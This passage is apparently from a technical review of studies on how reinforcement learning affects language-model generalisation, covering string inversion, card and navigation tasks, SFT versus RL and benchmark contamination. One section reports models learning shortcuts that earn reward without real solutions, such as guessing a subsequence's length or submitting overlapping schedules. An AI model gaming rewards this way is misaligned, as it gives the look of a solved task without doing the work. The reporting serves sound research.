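| Longer Outputs | Targets of six to ten digits |
| Longer Outputs and More Answers | Both changes together |
| Length Change | New functions whose output is one digit longer or shorter than the input |

Training ran for 200 updates, each on 16 problems drawn from a set of 50,000. The model therefore had almost no chance to memorise answers to particular prompts, so any memorisation must take another form.

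### One target, two methods

One of the held-out functions outputs the difference between each digit and the next, ignoring the sign, and compares the last digit with the first. Suppose the target output is 2125. The last comparison returns to the starting digit, so the rises and falls must cancel. Since 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, the digits can rise by 2, 1 and 2 and then fall by 5. Starting from 0 gives the input 0235, and starting from 1 gives 1346. Pang and Wang call this method derivation.

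The other method, enumeration, is to write down whole strings and test each one. Of the 10,000 four-digit strings, only ten produce 2125. A model that counted up from 0000 would reach 0235 on its 236th guess and 1346 on its 1,347th. If each guess took 20 tokens, the limit of 8,192 tokens would allow about 400 guesses. Each extra digit multiplies the number of strings to test by ten but adds only one equation to a derivation.

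The harder test sets can still be easy for a model that works backwards from the target. In one Length Change problem, the function replaces the first digit with the sum of the first and last digits modulo 5, reduces each middle digit modulo 5, and drops the last digit. The prompt asks for three inputs that produce 424331344. A solver can copy everything after the target's first digit into the middle of the input and put two digits that add up to 4 at the ends. This gives 0243313444, 1243313443 and 2243313442. A random ten-digit string would work about once in two million tries.

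### Derivation falls away, and one-to-one functions restore it

The model trained only on many-to-one functions, which Pang and Wang call Mono, scored just over 90% on the held-out functions and used derivation in 85% of its traces (its written working). Mono did generalise to new functions, although the researchers chose ones that shared building blocks with the training functions. Its accuracy stayed above 80% on More Answers. On the other three sets, it used derivation in less than half of its traces, and its accuracy on Length Change was only 6%. In most failures, the model kept trying digits in a loop until it ran out of tokens.

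They trained a second model, Mixed, on equal numbers of many-to-one and one-to-one problems. In a one-to-one function each output has exactly one input, so the model has to give only one. For example, a function might reverse the string and add 1 to each digit, with 9 becoming 0. To find the input that produces 4071, the model subtracts 1 from each digit to get 3960 and reverses it to get 0693.

Mixed did about as well as Mono on the in-distribution test and much better on the harder sets. Pang and Wang trained each model three times, with different random seeds and training samples. These are the results on Length Change, in per cent.

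| Run | Mono, accuracy | Mono, derivation | Mixed, accuracy | Mixed, derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 6.0 | 48.0 | 25.2 | 91.6 |
| First repeat | 5.7 | 46.0 | 21.6 | 95.1 |
| Second repeat | 4.1 | 50.8 | 18.3 | 93.2 |

The gain is surprising because problems with a single answer are less like the test problems, which ask for several. Pang and Wang checked some simpler explanations. Adding 18 more many-to-one functions to Mono's training gave it as much variety as Mixed had, but did not help. The one-to-one problems were not consistently harder, since Mixed earned less reward than Mono early in training but slightly more by the end. Mixed also beat Mono when they repeated the experiment with a different set of many-to-one functions. Those functions were easier, so the gap was smaller on most test sets, but it remained large on Length Change.

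### Choosing a method and carrying it out

Mixed used derivation more often than Mono, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gain. In the main run, Mono scored 6.0% on Length Change and used derivation in 48.0% of its traces, so those traces can't have averaged more than 12.5%. Mixed scored 25.2% and used enumeration in 8.4% of its traces. Even if all of those were correct, its derivation traces must have averaged at least 18%. Mixed therefore seems to have carried out derivations better as well, unless the two models used derivation on problems of different difficulty. It still failed about three quarters of the time, despite almost always using the right method.

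Changing the training mix also affected method and execution differently. Pang and Wang trained two more models, with one-to-one problems making up a quarter of the mix for one and three quarters for the other. Models trained on a larger share of one-to-one problems used derivation more often, but the equal mix produced the most accurate model. On 128 problems where the three models disagreed, the model with the most one-to-one training made execution errors on 32.8%, compared with 24.2% for the equal mix. It also gave too few answers on 11.7%, probably because most of its training problems asked for only one answer.

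In one failure, the function kept the last digit of a running total and output the last digit of that number's square. The target was 119641. The model set up the right equations, worked through the first few, wrote that it would solve the rest similarly, and submitted 102864 and 926844. Both strings produce the first three digits, 119, but get the fourth wrong. A correct answer is 102189.

The figures for derivation depend on labels from another language model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. It agreed with the researchers' own labels on 96 of 100 traces, so labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain a gap between 48% and 92%. The treatment of loops is a bigger problem, because the published figures count them as enumeration. Gemini labels a trace as a loop if most of it is repetition, so a model that starts a sound derivation, gets stuck and repeats itself until the token limit is counted as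 enumerating.

Harder problems give a model more opportunities to get stuck in a loop, and the tests used greedy decoding, which can make a loop difficult to leave. Reporting loops separately and testing with random sampling would help to show how often Mono chose the wrong method and how often it failed while using the right one.

### Predicting the method before the working begins

Pang and Wang also looked for signs of the method inside the models by training a linear classifier to predict a trace's label from the model's internal activations at various points. For Mono, the classifier did better than chance at the marker that opens the reasoning, before the model had written any of it, but for Mixed it did so only after the part of the trace that analyses the function. Pang and Wang suggest that Mono may start a problem with a method already chosen, while Mixed commits later and uses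 more information about the problem.

To set the chance baseline, they shuffled the labels only among problems with the same function and test set. A classifier still reached 76% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two labels) with these shuffled labels, so the function and test set alone predict much of the choice. The reported effect is what the activations add to that baseline.

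But problems with the same function and test set can differ in the length of the target and the number of answers required, and the model has read both before it starts reasoning. Since the labels count loops as enumeration, the classifier may be detecting that the model's reasoning is likely to end in a loop, not that the model has selected a method. A stronger test would change the activations and check whether the method changed too.

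### Bits per token

Pang and Wang explain the advantage of derivation by how much each token narrows the search. If there are $|\mathcal Y|$ possible answers and $|\mathcal Y^*|$ of them are correct, finding a correct one requires

$$D=\log_2\frac{|\mathcal Y|}{|\mathcal Y^*|}$$

bits of information, where one bit halves the number of candidates. For the target 2125, there are 10,000 strings and ten correct ones, so $D$ is about 10. A wrong guess rules out one string, which is worth about 0.00014 bits. Working out that the 5 must cancel the other three differences leaves only the correct strings, so it is worth all ten bits. If each token supplies at most $\log_2 b$ bits, an answer of $T$ tokens can succeed reliably only if $T\log_2 b\ge D$. On harder problems $D$ grows while the token limit stays the same, so enumeration fails first.

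The link to training comes from the advantage. Let $p(s)$ be the probability that the policy will finish with a correct answer, given the text $s$ so far. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, $p(s)$ is also the expected return. The advantage of token $a_t$ is then the change it makes to that probability:

$$A(s_t,a_t)=p(s_{t+1})-p(s_t)$$

As with the progress reward in the BARL experiments, the intermediate values cancel, so the changes over a whole answer add up to $R-p(s_0)$. The policy gradient therefore favours tokens that make success more likely, even though the reward comes only at the end. Pang and Wang show that GRPO's average update points in nearly the same direction when the groups are large. This holds only on average over many answers, because GRPO gives every step of a single answer the same credit.

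Derivation has a clearer advantage over enumeration when the function is one-to-one, because enumeration, unlike derivation, depends on luck, and only one string is correct. Suppose a model has time to guess 400 of 10,000 strings. If ten are correct, it finds at least one about 34% of the time, which earns it at least part of the reward. If only one is correct, it succeeds 4% of the time.

Two further experiments support the account. In one, Pang and Wang cut the token limit in training from about 8,000 to 5,000. In the other, they added restrictions to the prompts, such as a list of digits that could not come first, which left fewer correct answers. Both changes made derivation more common on the harder sets, but they improved accuracy less consistently, and Mixed remained the best model overall.

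Bits and advantage differ slightly. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% supplies one bit, and so does raising it from 40% to 80%, but the advantages are 0.1 and 0.4. A method can also supply many bits per token without being general. A model that recalls a stored answer gets all $D$ bits in a few tokens, fewer than any derivation needs. When Zhang and colleagues limited answers to 32 tokens and repeated the same problems, their model learned to recall answers. Pang and Wang's model hardly ever saw a problem twice, so a tighter limit favoured derivation instead.

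The account also describes which methods training reinforces, but Mono already used derivation on most problems like those in training, so this doesn't directly explain why it switched to enumeration on harder ones. Perhaps enumeration earned enough reward in training to remain a fallback for functions that were hard for the model to analyse, and the harder sets contained more of those.

The main results also come from only one base model. Pang and Wang tried two others but left them out of the main study. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1% on the in-distribution test after training, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8% within 20 updates. It remains unknown whether a model as capable as Qwen3-4B-Instruct would also abandon derivation on harder problems.

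Mixed also did better than Mono on six mathematics benchmarks that neither model had trained on, averaging 39.8% against 35.9%. This is weak evidence of broader transfer, because seven problems account for nearly nine tenths of the difference in the average. Mixed solved three of the 30 problems on AIME 2025, where Mono solved none. It also solved one more problem than Mono on AIME 2024 and three more on AMC 2023, another school competition.

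### When a shortcut already earns the reward

Mono's working was mostly sound on problems like those in training. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, found a case where reinforcement learning favoured shortcuts from the start. They trained the same Qwen model with GRPO on two tasks, using lists of different lengths for training and testing.

One task is to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list, which is the longest set of numbers that rise when read in order. In the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, it is 335, 452, 606. When the reward checked only the subsequence's length (3 in this example), the model stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates. By the end of training, a majority vote over 256 answers gave the right length on 58% of test problems but the right subsequence on only 8%.

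A length is much easier to guess than a subsequence. Of the 120 ways to order five different numbers, 61 have a longest increasing subsequence of length 3, so a model that always answered 3 would be right about half the time. (The proportion in the experiment would differ somewhat, because it used only lists with a single best solution.)

Alam and Rastogi then tried to predict the model's answers from simple features of each list, such as how often the numbers rise. The features explained almost none of the variation in the base model's answers but 74% of the variation in the trained model's. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had learned heuristics. But a model that solved every problem correctly would also be easy to predict, because some of the features are the results of limited searches for the subsequence, which would often find the right length on such short lists.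 The low score for subsequences is better evidence of a shortcut.

The result changed when the reward required the whole subsequence to match exactly. The majority vote then gave the right subsequence on 42% of problems and the right length on 63%. This may partly explain why derivation developed at all in string inversion, where the checker runs the function on each submitted string and a plausible number is not enough.

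The other task is to choose as many activities as possible from a timetable without any overlap. Sorting the activities by finishing time and then taking each one that fits always works. The share of test problems with a correct majority-vote schedule rose from 0.4% to 34% when training rewarded only the number of activities, and to 72% when it rewarded the schedule itself. Yet only 2% of the answers began with a correctly sorted list. Alam and Rastogi conclude that the written sort is superficial and doesn't drive the final schedule.

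That goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A model can choose the right activities from a partly sorted list if it finds the next one that fits each time. The longest correctly ordered stretch averaged about half the list, and the researchers counted an answer as unsorted if their program couldn't extract a full list from it. The result does show that the written steps are not an exact record of how the model reached its schedule.

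When the researchers rewarded only the sort, the model learned to submit the whole sorted list as its schedule, including activities that overlapped, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. The model could still recover if they switched to rewarding the number of activities after ten updates, but when they switched after 30, it failed to improve even on the training problems during the remaining 90 updates. GRPO would have had nothing to reinforce if the model no longer produced any correct answers.

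### Problems that need a new method

In string inversion, derivation would also have worked on the harder sets. *OMEGA*, by contrast, includes tests in which the method learned in training becomes impractical. One training problem is to count the five-letter words that can be formed from three c's, two a's and two t's, which a model can do by working through the cases. The test problem is to count the words of length $n$ when there are $n-1$ copies of each of three letters. Working through the cases is no longer practical, but there is a much shorter solution. Unlimited copies of each letter would give $3^n$ words, and only the three words that repeat a single letter need more copies than are available, so the answer is $3^n-3$.

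The researchers trained the same Qwen model with GRPO on 1,000 problems for each experiment. Accuracy stayed low, often at 0%, on the tests that required a new method. Only one of the seven problem families improved notably, by ten percentage points, and there the model was solving the simpler variants with its old method.

In another family, the task was to find the rank of a matrix, which is the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, any that can be built from the others. Training raised accuracy by 56 percentage points on ordinary matrices but lowered it from 70% to 40% on matrices with a special structure. One test matrix has ones and zeros in a chessboard pattern, so it has only two different rows and its rank is 2. The standard method from training would also find this quickly by subtracting the repeated rows, so the model's failure to find a new method can't fully explain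 a fall on problems like this one.

The same study contains good evidence of generalisation. On logic puzzles in which clues match people to houses, training raised accuracy from about 30% to 91% at the difficulty levels used in training and to 83% on harder puzzles. But accuracy on the hardest greatest-common-divisor problems stayed at 3%, whether training covered the two easiest of five levels or the four easiest. When a problem required two skills that the model had learned separately, training usually raised accuracy by less than six points.

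### Training data that leads to a general method

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies how easy problems affect what a model learns from hard ones. In its theoretical task, the input describes two separate chains of nodes and gives a starting node. The model has to name the last node in that node's chain, and is rewarded only for this final answer. The efficient method is to follow the links one at a time, but a policy that wanders back and forth within the right chain also earns full reward eventually.

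They analysed a one-layer transformer that starts with a slight preference for moving forwards. Suppose a share $c$ of the training problems start within a fixed distance of the end of a chain, and the rest start far away. The model then learns to move forwards with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ per step, in a time of order $n^2/(c\,\varepsilon^2)$ for chains of length $n$. The learned policy works from any starting node. If all the problems start far from the end, the policy stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with $n$.

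Easy problems matter because the untrained policy sometimes jumps to an unrelated node. After a jump, it is equally likely to finish at the end of either chain, so the reward doesn't show whether its earlier steps were good. If the policy jumps on 10% of steps, it completes three steps without a jump 73% of the time, but fifty steps only 0.5% of the time. Short problems let training reinforce the forward step, which the policy can then repeat on long ones.

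Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this idea on systems of arithmetic equations in which each variable can depend on several others. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on different ranges of complexity and tested them all on problems of complexity 15.

| Complexity of training problems | Accuracy at complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model trained on levels 1 to 10 did far better than the model trained only on problems as hard as the test problems, even though it never saw a problem that hard. Easy problems also helped when the researchers held constant the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems, so variety alone doesn't explain the gain. Training only on very easy problems failed too. Krishnamurthy and colleagues likewise found that training on problems no harder than those in the earlier fine-tuning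 brought no out-of-distribution gain. The theory predicts almost no learning from hard problems alone. Given the 52.9%, a real language model seems to depend less on easy problems than the theory implies.

One-to-one functions may have a similar role in string inversion. Besides being easier, they let a correct derivation lead directly to the one right answer, so training can reinforce its steps more reliably.

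The starting model also needs the right skills before reinforcement learning begins. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reduce a long string to a single target letter. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time would have exceeded the 256-token limit, so the model needed shortcuts. For example, if "ae" can be shortened to "c" and "bc" to "a", the model can shorten "bae" to "a" in one step. The researchers call a valid shortcut of this kind a macro.

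Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 14 of 80 test problems within 1,024 attempts each, and none of the 32 hardest. Afterwards it could solve problems of the hardest kinds within 16 attempts. Macros were rare at first but eventually became more common than single-rule steps, and the model reused them on later problems.

Imitating the model's own successful answers worked less well. Accuracy improved faster at first but then levelled off, and the model produced many more invalid shortcuts. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so an answer could contain an invalid step and still earn it. Imitation copies such a step along with the rest of the answer, whereas GRPO also compares successes with failures. If two of four answers succeed, and an invalid step appears in one success and both failures, GRPO makes that step less likely because it appears in a larger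 share of the failures.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied the data from which the model first learned the rules. Macros emerged readily when these data contained many runs of consecutive shortening steps. In a control, they kept the same share of shortening steps as in one of the successful versions but broke up many of the runs. Few macros then emerged, so the model needed to have seen the steps in sequence, not just individually.

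A repeat of the main experiment trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. Fine-tuning taught the model to remove one gate at a time, and a limit of 128 tokens again made shortcuts necessary on harder circuits. Reinforcement learning taught it two macros. It applied them correctly to all 42 relevant test circuits, which had new variable names, so it had learned general rules rather than stored strings. It also applied a closely related macro, which training had never required, in seven of nine cases. But it never used the rule that "(X and Y) or X" equals X, although 11 of the test circuits allowed it. The related macro, like the two from training, removes a part of the circuit whose value is constant, while this rule depends on a different principle.

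## Card games and street navigation: evidence that reinforcement learning generalises better than imitation

Reinforcement learning can fail on changed problems and still generalise better than the usual alternative, supervised fine-tuning. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared the two on a card game and a navigation task. When they changed either the rules or the images at test time, reinforcement learning did better in every comparison.

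### The card game and the streets

In the card game, the model receives four playing cards and must write a formula that uses each card's number once and equals 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of them. Suppose the cards are an ace, a 3, a king and a 6. Under the training rule, 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 makes 24. When the king counts as 13, the same formula gives 33, and a correct answer is (13 − 6 + 1) × 3.

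In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through real streets, moving forward, turning or stopping at each point. In training it names each turn by compass direction, such as "northeast", but in the test it has to choose from left, right, slightly left and slightly right. Both tasks have a text version and a version with pictures, in which the model must read the cards or recognise landmarks.

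Chu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open-weight model that handles text and images, on correct answers to produce a starting checkpoint. They then gave one copy more fine-tuning and trained another with PPO, using the same amount of compute for each. During reinforcement learning, the model received feedback from a checker when an answer was wrong and could try again, with up to five attempts at a hand of cards and two in navigation.

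| Task under the new rule | Starting checkpoint | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card scores are the share of hands solved. The navigation scores are the share of individual steps that match an expert's.

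On text navigation, reinforcement learning more than halved the error rate, while further fine-tuning reduced accuracy to 1.3%. The fine-tuned model may still have known how to navigate, because answering with compass directions when the new format requires relative ones could by itself produce such a low score. The written directions often give both, as in "turn left to face east", so the new format requires a different word from the same sentence. In a printed example of the failure, the model answers "northwest" although the prompt allows only the four relative directions. Moving forward is the same action in both formats, but the printed routes begin with a turn and an episode ends after repeated mistakes, so a model with this fault would rarely reach a step it could get right.

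Measuring accuracy per step also makes the models look more successful than measuring whole routes would. If errors were independent, a model with 91.8% accuracy per step would complete a ten-step route 42% of the time, up from 12% for the starting checkpoint. With images, models trained by either method completed no more than 1% of routes under the new format.

### Red cards and new cities

For the image shifts, Chu and colleagues kept the rules the same but trained the model on black cards and tested it on red ones. Reinforcement learning raised the share of hands solved from 23.6% to 41.2%, while more fine-tuning lowered it to 13.7%. For navigation, they trained on routes in New York and tested on 18 routes in nine cities around the world. The starting checkpoint completed three routes (16.7%), the fine-tuned model two (11.1%) and the model trained with reinforcement learning 14 (77.8%).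 The best earlier system had scored 44%. With only 18 routes, the highest score has a standard error of about ten percentage points, but chance is very unlikely to explain a rise from three to 14.

Reinforcement learning also made the model better at reading the cards, while further fine-tuning made it worse. This may be partly because the reward deducted 1.5 points for misreading a card, which trained recognition directly. Fine-tuning on card images also scored poorly under the training rule. Ten more runs with different settings never scored far above 30%, so the poor score on red cards was not purely a failure to generalise.

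### Better than imitation, but not robust

The path-finding task suggests that reinforcement learning generalises better partly because it trains on fresh answers from the current model, while imitation trains the model to reproduce a fixed set. Despite this advantage, the model still failed on 85% of text hands under the new card values after reinforcement learning.

The gain on cards also depended on the number of attempts allowed per hand. In a separate comparison with equal compute, reinforcement learning with one attempt improved the score under the new rule by only 0.48 percentage points. With three, five and ten attempts, the gains were 2.15, 2.99 and 5.99 points. A hand counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, so these results measure both how well a model reads the new rule and how well it uses feedback.

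In both tasks, the prompt includes the new rule. In the card game, for example, a king is now worth 13, but the arithmetic is much the same as before. The tasks therefore mainly test whether the model can still follow instructions after training. String inversion prompts also include the function, but the harder problems need longer derivations, and on those the model often resorted to guessing. The same training method can therefore produce both results.

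The printed card prompt gives the new values at the top, but its answer template still includes the rule that face cards count as 10. If the experiments used this template, the model received contradictory instructions, which could have lowered all the card scores.

Reinforcement learning also needed a suitable starting point. Without any fine-tuning, every run on the text card game failed because the base model wrote long, unstructured answers that earned no useful reward. Chu and colleagues also tried starting from a checkpoint with so much fine-tuning that its accuracy on the new direction format was below 1%, and reinforcement learning didn't restore that accuracy. Training used only the old format, so the reward gave the model no incentive to start reading the list of allowed directions again.

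### When the prompt never changes

If every training prompt says that a king counts as 10, a model can ignore that instruction and still answer correctly. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue that this explains much of supervised fine-tuning's failure to generalise. They tested this on the card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

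After fine-tuning on correct moves without any reasoning, the two models solved 98% and 92% of Sokoban puzzles with the training commands. When the prompt renamed the commands, for example to 1 for up and 2 for down, both scored zero. Lin and colleagues then built a "fake" test in which the prompt gave the new names but the scorer accepted only the old ones. The models solved 93% and 90% of these puzzles. They could still solve Sokoban but no longer followed the line that named the moves.

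The same test suggests that Llama often kept using the old rule on the cards, since it scored 68% by that rule although the prompt stated a new one. Qwen scored only 1% by the old rule, so ignoring the stated rule doesn't explain its card failures.

The researchers remedied this by varying the instructions. For each Sokoban example, they replaced the four commands with random words and explained the words' meanings in the prompt. Models fine-tuned on these examples scored between 84% and 92% with unfamiliar commands. For the card game, the researchers varied the values of the face cards. They also tried adding written reasoning to the training answers. The following are Llama's success rates on the card game.

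| Training | Face cards count as 10 | All count as 5 | Count as 11, 12 and 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Answers, varied prompts | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| Reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
| Reasoning, varied prompts | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

Varied prompts largely solved the problem when face cards counted as 5, but hardly helped when they counted as 11, 12 and 13, as in the original study. In that case, both the rule and the numbers above 10 were new to the model, and success required written reasoning. Qwen showed the same pattern. Its score rose from 6% to 7% with varied prompts and to 86% with written reasoning.

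However, the reasoning came from another Qwen model that the researchers had first trained with reinforcement learning on the same task. They sampled 16 answers to each problem and kept the correct ones. Fine-tuning on this data shows that imitation can pass on a general method, but not that the method would have been available without reinforcement learning.

The comparison with reinforcement learning also has weaknesses. On Sokoban, the Llama model trained with reinforcement learning solved only 43% of puzzles like those it was trained on, so it had not learned the task well enough to be a strong baseline. The researchers chose checkpoints by their average score on the reported tests, as in the BARL experiments. The Sokoban result with renamed commands is still strong evidence, because neither problem could explain a change as large as zero to about 90%.

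### Matching the amount of training data

Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on many more solutions than supervised fine-tuning does. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this explains why it generalises better. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, then measured its average score on 12 benchmarks in other areas, including science, planning and common-sense reasoning.

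For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base model on solutions from two sources: a larger model, Qwen3-14B, and the model they had just trained with GRPO. The small datasets held one correct solution per problem. The large ones matched the total number of solutions seen in reinforcement learning, about 138,000, of which 71% had wrong final answers.

| Training | One solution per problem | About 138,000 solutions |
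|---|---|---|
| Imitating Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Imitating the GRPO-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

The base model scored 33.8 and GRPO raised this to 43.8, so imitation on the larger datasets could match GRPO. The best mixture's lead over GRPO is too small to establish that imitation is better. It is about one standard error of the difference, counting only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. The researchers did not measure how much scores vary between training runs. On another base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and GRPO 42.5.

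The score depended heavily on which model produced the solutions. In the best large mixture, 90% came from the model trained with GRPO. Imitating only Qwen3-14B left the score seven points below reinforcement learning, even with the same number of solutions. The study is therefore good evidence that supervised training can preserve what reinforcement learning has found, but not that it can replace reinforcement learning in finding it.

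Training once on the full set of solutions gave better results than repeating a smaller set for the same amount of training. Solutions with wrong answers did little harm, perhaps because much of their working was sound. Replacing about 10,000 of them with correct solutions changed the score only from 43.7 to 43.4.

Answer format may explain some of the difference between methods. On MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, the model trained to imitate one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. The scorer probably couldn't extract many of its answers. GRPO beat this model by 8.9 points on average, and about 6.3 of those points come from MMLU-Pro and a variant of it.

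### Rare methods and a theorem about them

Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to rare solution methods. They used a language model to sort the training solutions into 138 methods, such as modular arithmetic and proof by contradiction, and found more rare methods in larger datasets. When they trained only on solutions with common methods, the model used rare methods 455 times on MMLU-Pro instead of 550, and its correct answers with such methods fell from 108 to 40. The data clearly influenced which methods the model used, but these counts don't show that accuracy fell, since the model could have solved the same questions in other ways.

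Their theorem covers a simple case in which each question has $K$ correct answers, each with its own cue. A training prompt mixes the cues for all $K$ answers with filler words, so any of these answers earns the reward. A test prompt contains only one cue, so only the matching answer is correct. In the supervised data, one answer per question is common and the others are rare.

The model is a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that sets how much weight each word gets. It already maps each cue to its answer, and has to learn to attend to the cues. It starts with equal attention on everything and is trained with a single large update. Reinforcement learning follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, with no sampled answers and no KL penalty.

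Under these assumptions, the error after reinforcement learning is of order $1/K^3$, whichever cues appear in the test. Fine-tuning achieves the same order of error for answers that make up at least $1/\log K$ of the supervised data for their question. For answers that make up $1/K$ or less, fine-tuning succeeds at most half the time.

If the theorem is taken literally, the two thresholds for $K=100$ are 22% and 1%. At most four answers can each make up 22% of the data, so the guarantee for fine-tuning can cover only a few methods at once. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why imitation neglects rare methods than for showing how more data would let imitation match reinforcement learning on all of them.

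The favourable result for reinforcement learning also depends on the theorem's idealised training. In the path-finding task, unequal starting probabilities and random sampling made the policy lose correct solutions. The theorem excludes both, so its policy keeps all $K$ answers almost equally likely.

### Transfer from mathematics to law and medicine

Changing the value of a king in a card game is a small shift compared with moving from mathematics to medicine. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 public models trained with reinforcement learning to the models they started from, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and a third group that included law, finance and medicine. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the areas the models were trained on and fell by 3.2 points in other areas.

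Individual results varied widely around the average. Outside their training areas, six models improved and 12 got worse. One programming model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points on programming and lost 23 elsewhere, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained about 25 in both. Hu and colleagues attribute poor transfer to reinforcement learning itself, but the difference between these two models suggests that the starting model and other details of training also matter.

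Gains transferred well between mathematics and programming. Public models trained only on mathematics improved by 2.2 points on mathematics and 4.8 on programming. Those trained only on programming improved by 9.5 points on programming and 15.4 on mathematics. But models trained on either or both lost an average of 0.3 points on the group of subjects that includes law, finance and medicine.

Public models differ in many ways, so the researchers also trained three models themselves. They started each one from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, and trained it on 40,000 problems from a single area.

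- Training on mathematics improved mathematics and programming, but lowered scores in law, finance and medicine.
- Training on programming improved programming, with less reliable transfer to mathematics, and also lowered scores in the third group.
- Training on problems that required specialist knowledge improved mathematics, but lowered scores on the tests of such knowledge.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to how similar the reasoning is between subjects. Mathematics and programming both use exact steps in a fixed order, while a legal question and a medical one may have little in common. Not every model showed the loss outside the training area. When they repeated the mathematics training on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, it gained 6.5 points on mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere, both statistically significant.

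Hou and colleagues found a ten-point gain outside mathematics, which seems to conflict with these results, but about four fifths of it came from three of their 12 benchmarks. On one of those three, MMLU-Pro, the base model had scored no better than guessing. Reinforcement learning may have taught that model to work through a question and give a readable answer, which helps in any subject. Hu and colleagues' model could already do this, so it had less to gain outside mathematics.

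### Reweighting what the model can already do

Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, connect the size of a gain to the starting model's chance of success. They analyse the best policy under a KL penalty. If the starting model answers a prompt correctly with probability $Q$, the best policy does so with probability

$$f(Q)=\frac{Qa}{1-Q+Qa},\qquad a=e^{1/\beta}$$

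where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta=0.25$, $a$ is about 55. A prompt that the starting model gets right 0.1% of the time rises to 5%, one at 10% rises to 86%, and one at 90% rises to almost 100%. The gain is largest when the model starts at about 12%. If it starts at exactly zero, it stays there.

This formula describes the optimum, not how GRPO approaches it. With $\beta=0.001$, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, $a$ is about $10^{434}$, so almost any non-zero chance of success would become near-certainty at the optimum. Training stops well short of this because it never samples the very rare successes. The formula also treats each prompt separately, so it can't predict what happens on prompts outside the training set, where any change comes from parameters that the prompts share.

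Ni and colleagues therefore also trained small transformers from scratch, which let them control exactly what the models had seen before GRPO. The tasks were to replace each character in a string according to a fixed table, or to move the first character to the end. They first trained each model on a large dataset, then fine-tuned it on familiar problems and finally applied GRPO to either familiar or new ones.

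| New problems | None in the initial training data | Some in the initial training data |
|---|---|---|
| Three replacement steps instead of one or two | 0% after GRPO | Gains of 8 to 39 points |
| Seven characters instead of five or six | 0% after GRPO | Gains of up to 21 points |
| The same task in a different alphabet | 0% after GRPO | Gains of up to 30 points |
| One replacement and one shift, instead of two of the same | 0% after GRPO | Gains of up to 10 points |

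The gains on combined operations were small partly because the starting model had already improved so much. When only 2.5% of the initial data combined the two operations, the starting model solved 75% of such problems before GRPO.

Training on one kind of problem sometimes improved accuracy on another. When the initial data included some three-step problems, GRPO on two-step problems improved three-step accuracy, but GRPO on one-step problems did not. GRPO on the original letters lowered accuracy in the different alphabet. The model also remained poor at strings that mixed the two alphabets, although the rule was the same.

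In one exception to the general pattern, a model that had seen only two-step and three-step problems scored zero on one-step problems, but GRPO on those problems raised its accuracy by six points. The model had already learned the single step, because every longer problem contained it. A model that scores zero on a new task may therefore still have skills that reinforcement learning can build on.

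## Mathematics benchmarks: recalled answers and problems that have been altered

A model can also have memorised a benchmark's answers before reinforcement learning starts, if its pretraining text included the problems and solutions. This is called contamination, and researchers began to take it seriously in reinforcement learning when they found that training with seemingly useless rewards still improved benchmark scores.

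*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of what happens when rewards are unreliable, describes a training run that rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from 2024, at random. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards went to correct answers. Qwen2.5 models improved even when the rewards went to wrong answers. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

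A model can't learn any mathematics from a random reward, because each answer's advantage in a GRPO group averages to zero over the random draws, whether the answer is right or wrong. When a model's score rises after training on random rewards, the gain must have come from something already in the model.

### Half a question and a fresh set of sums

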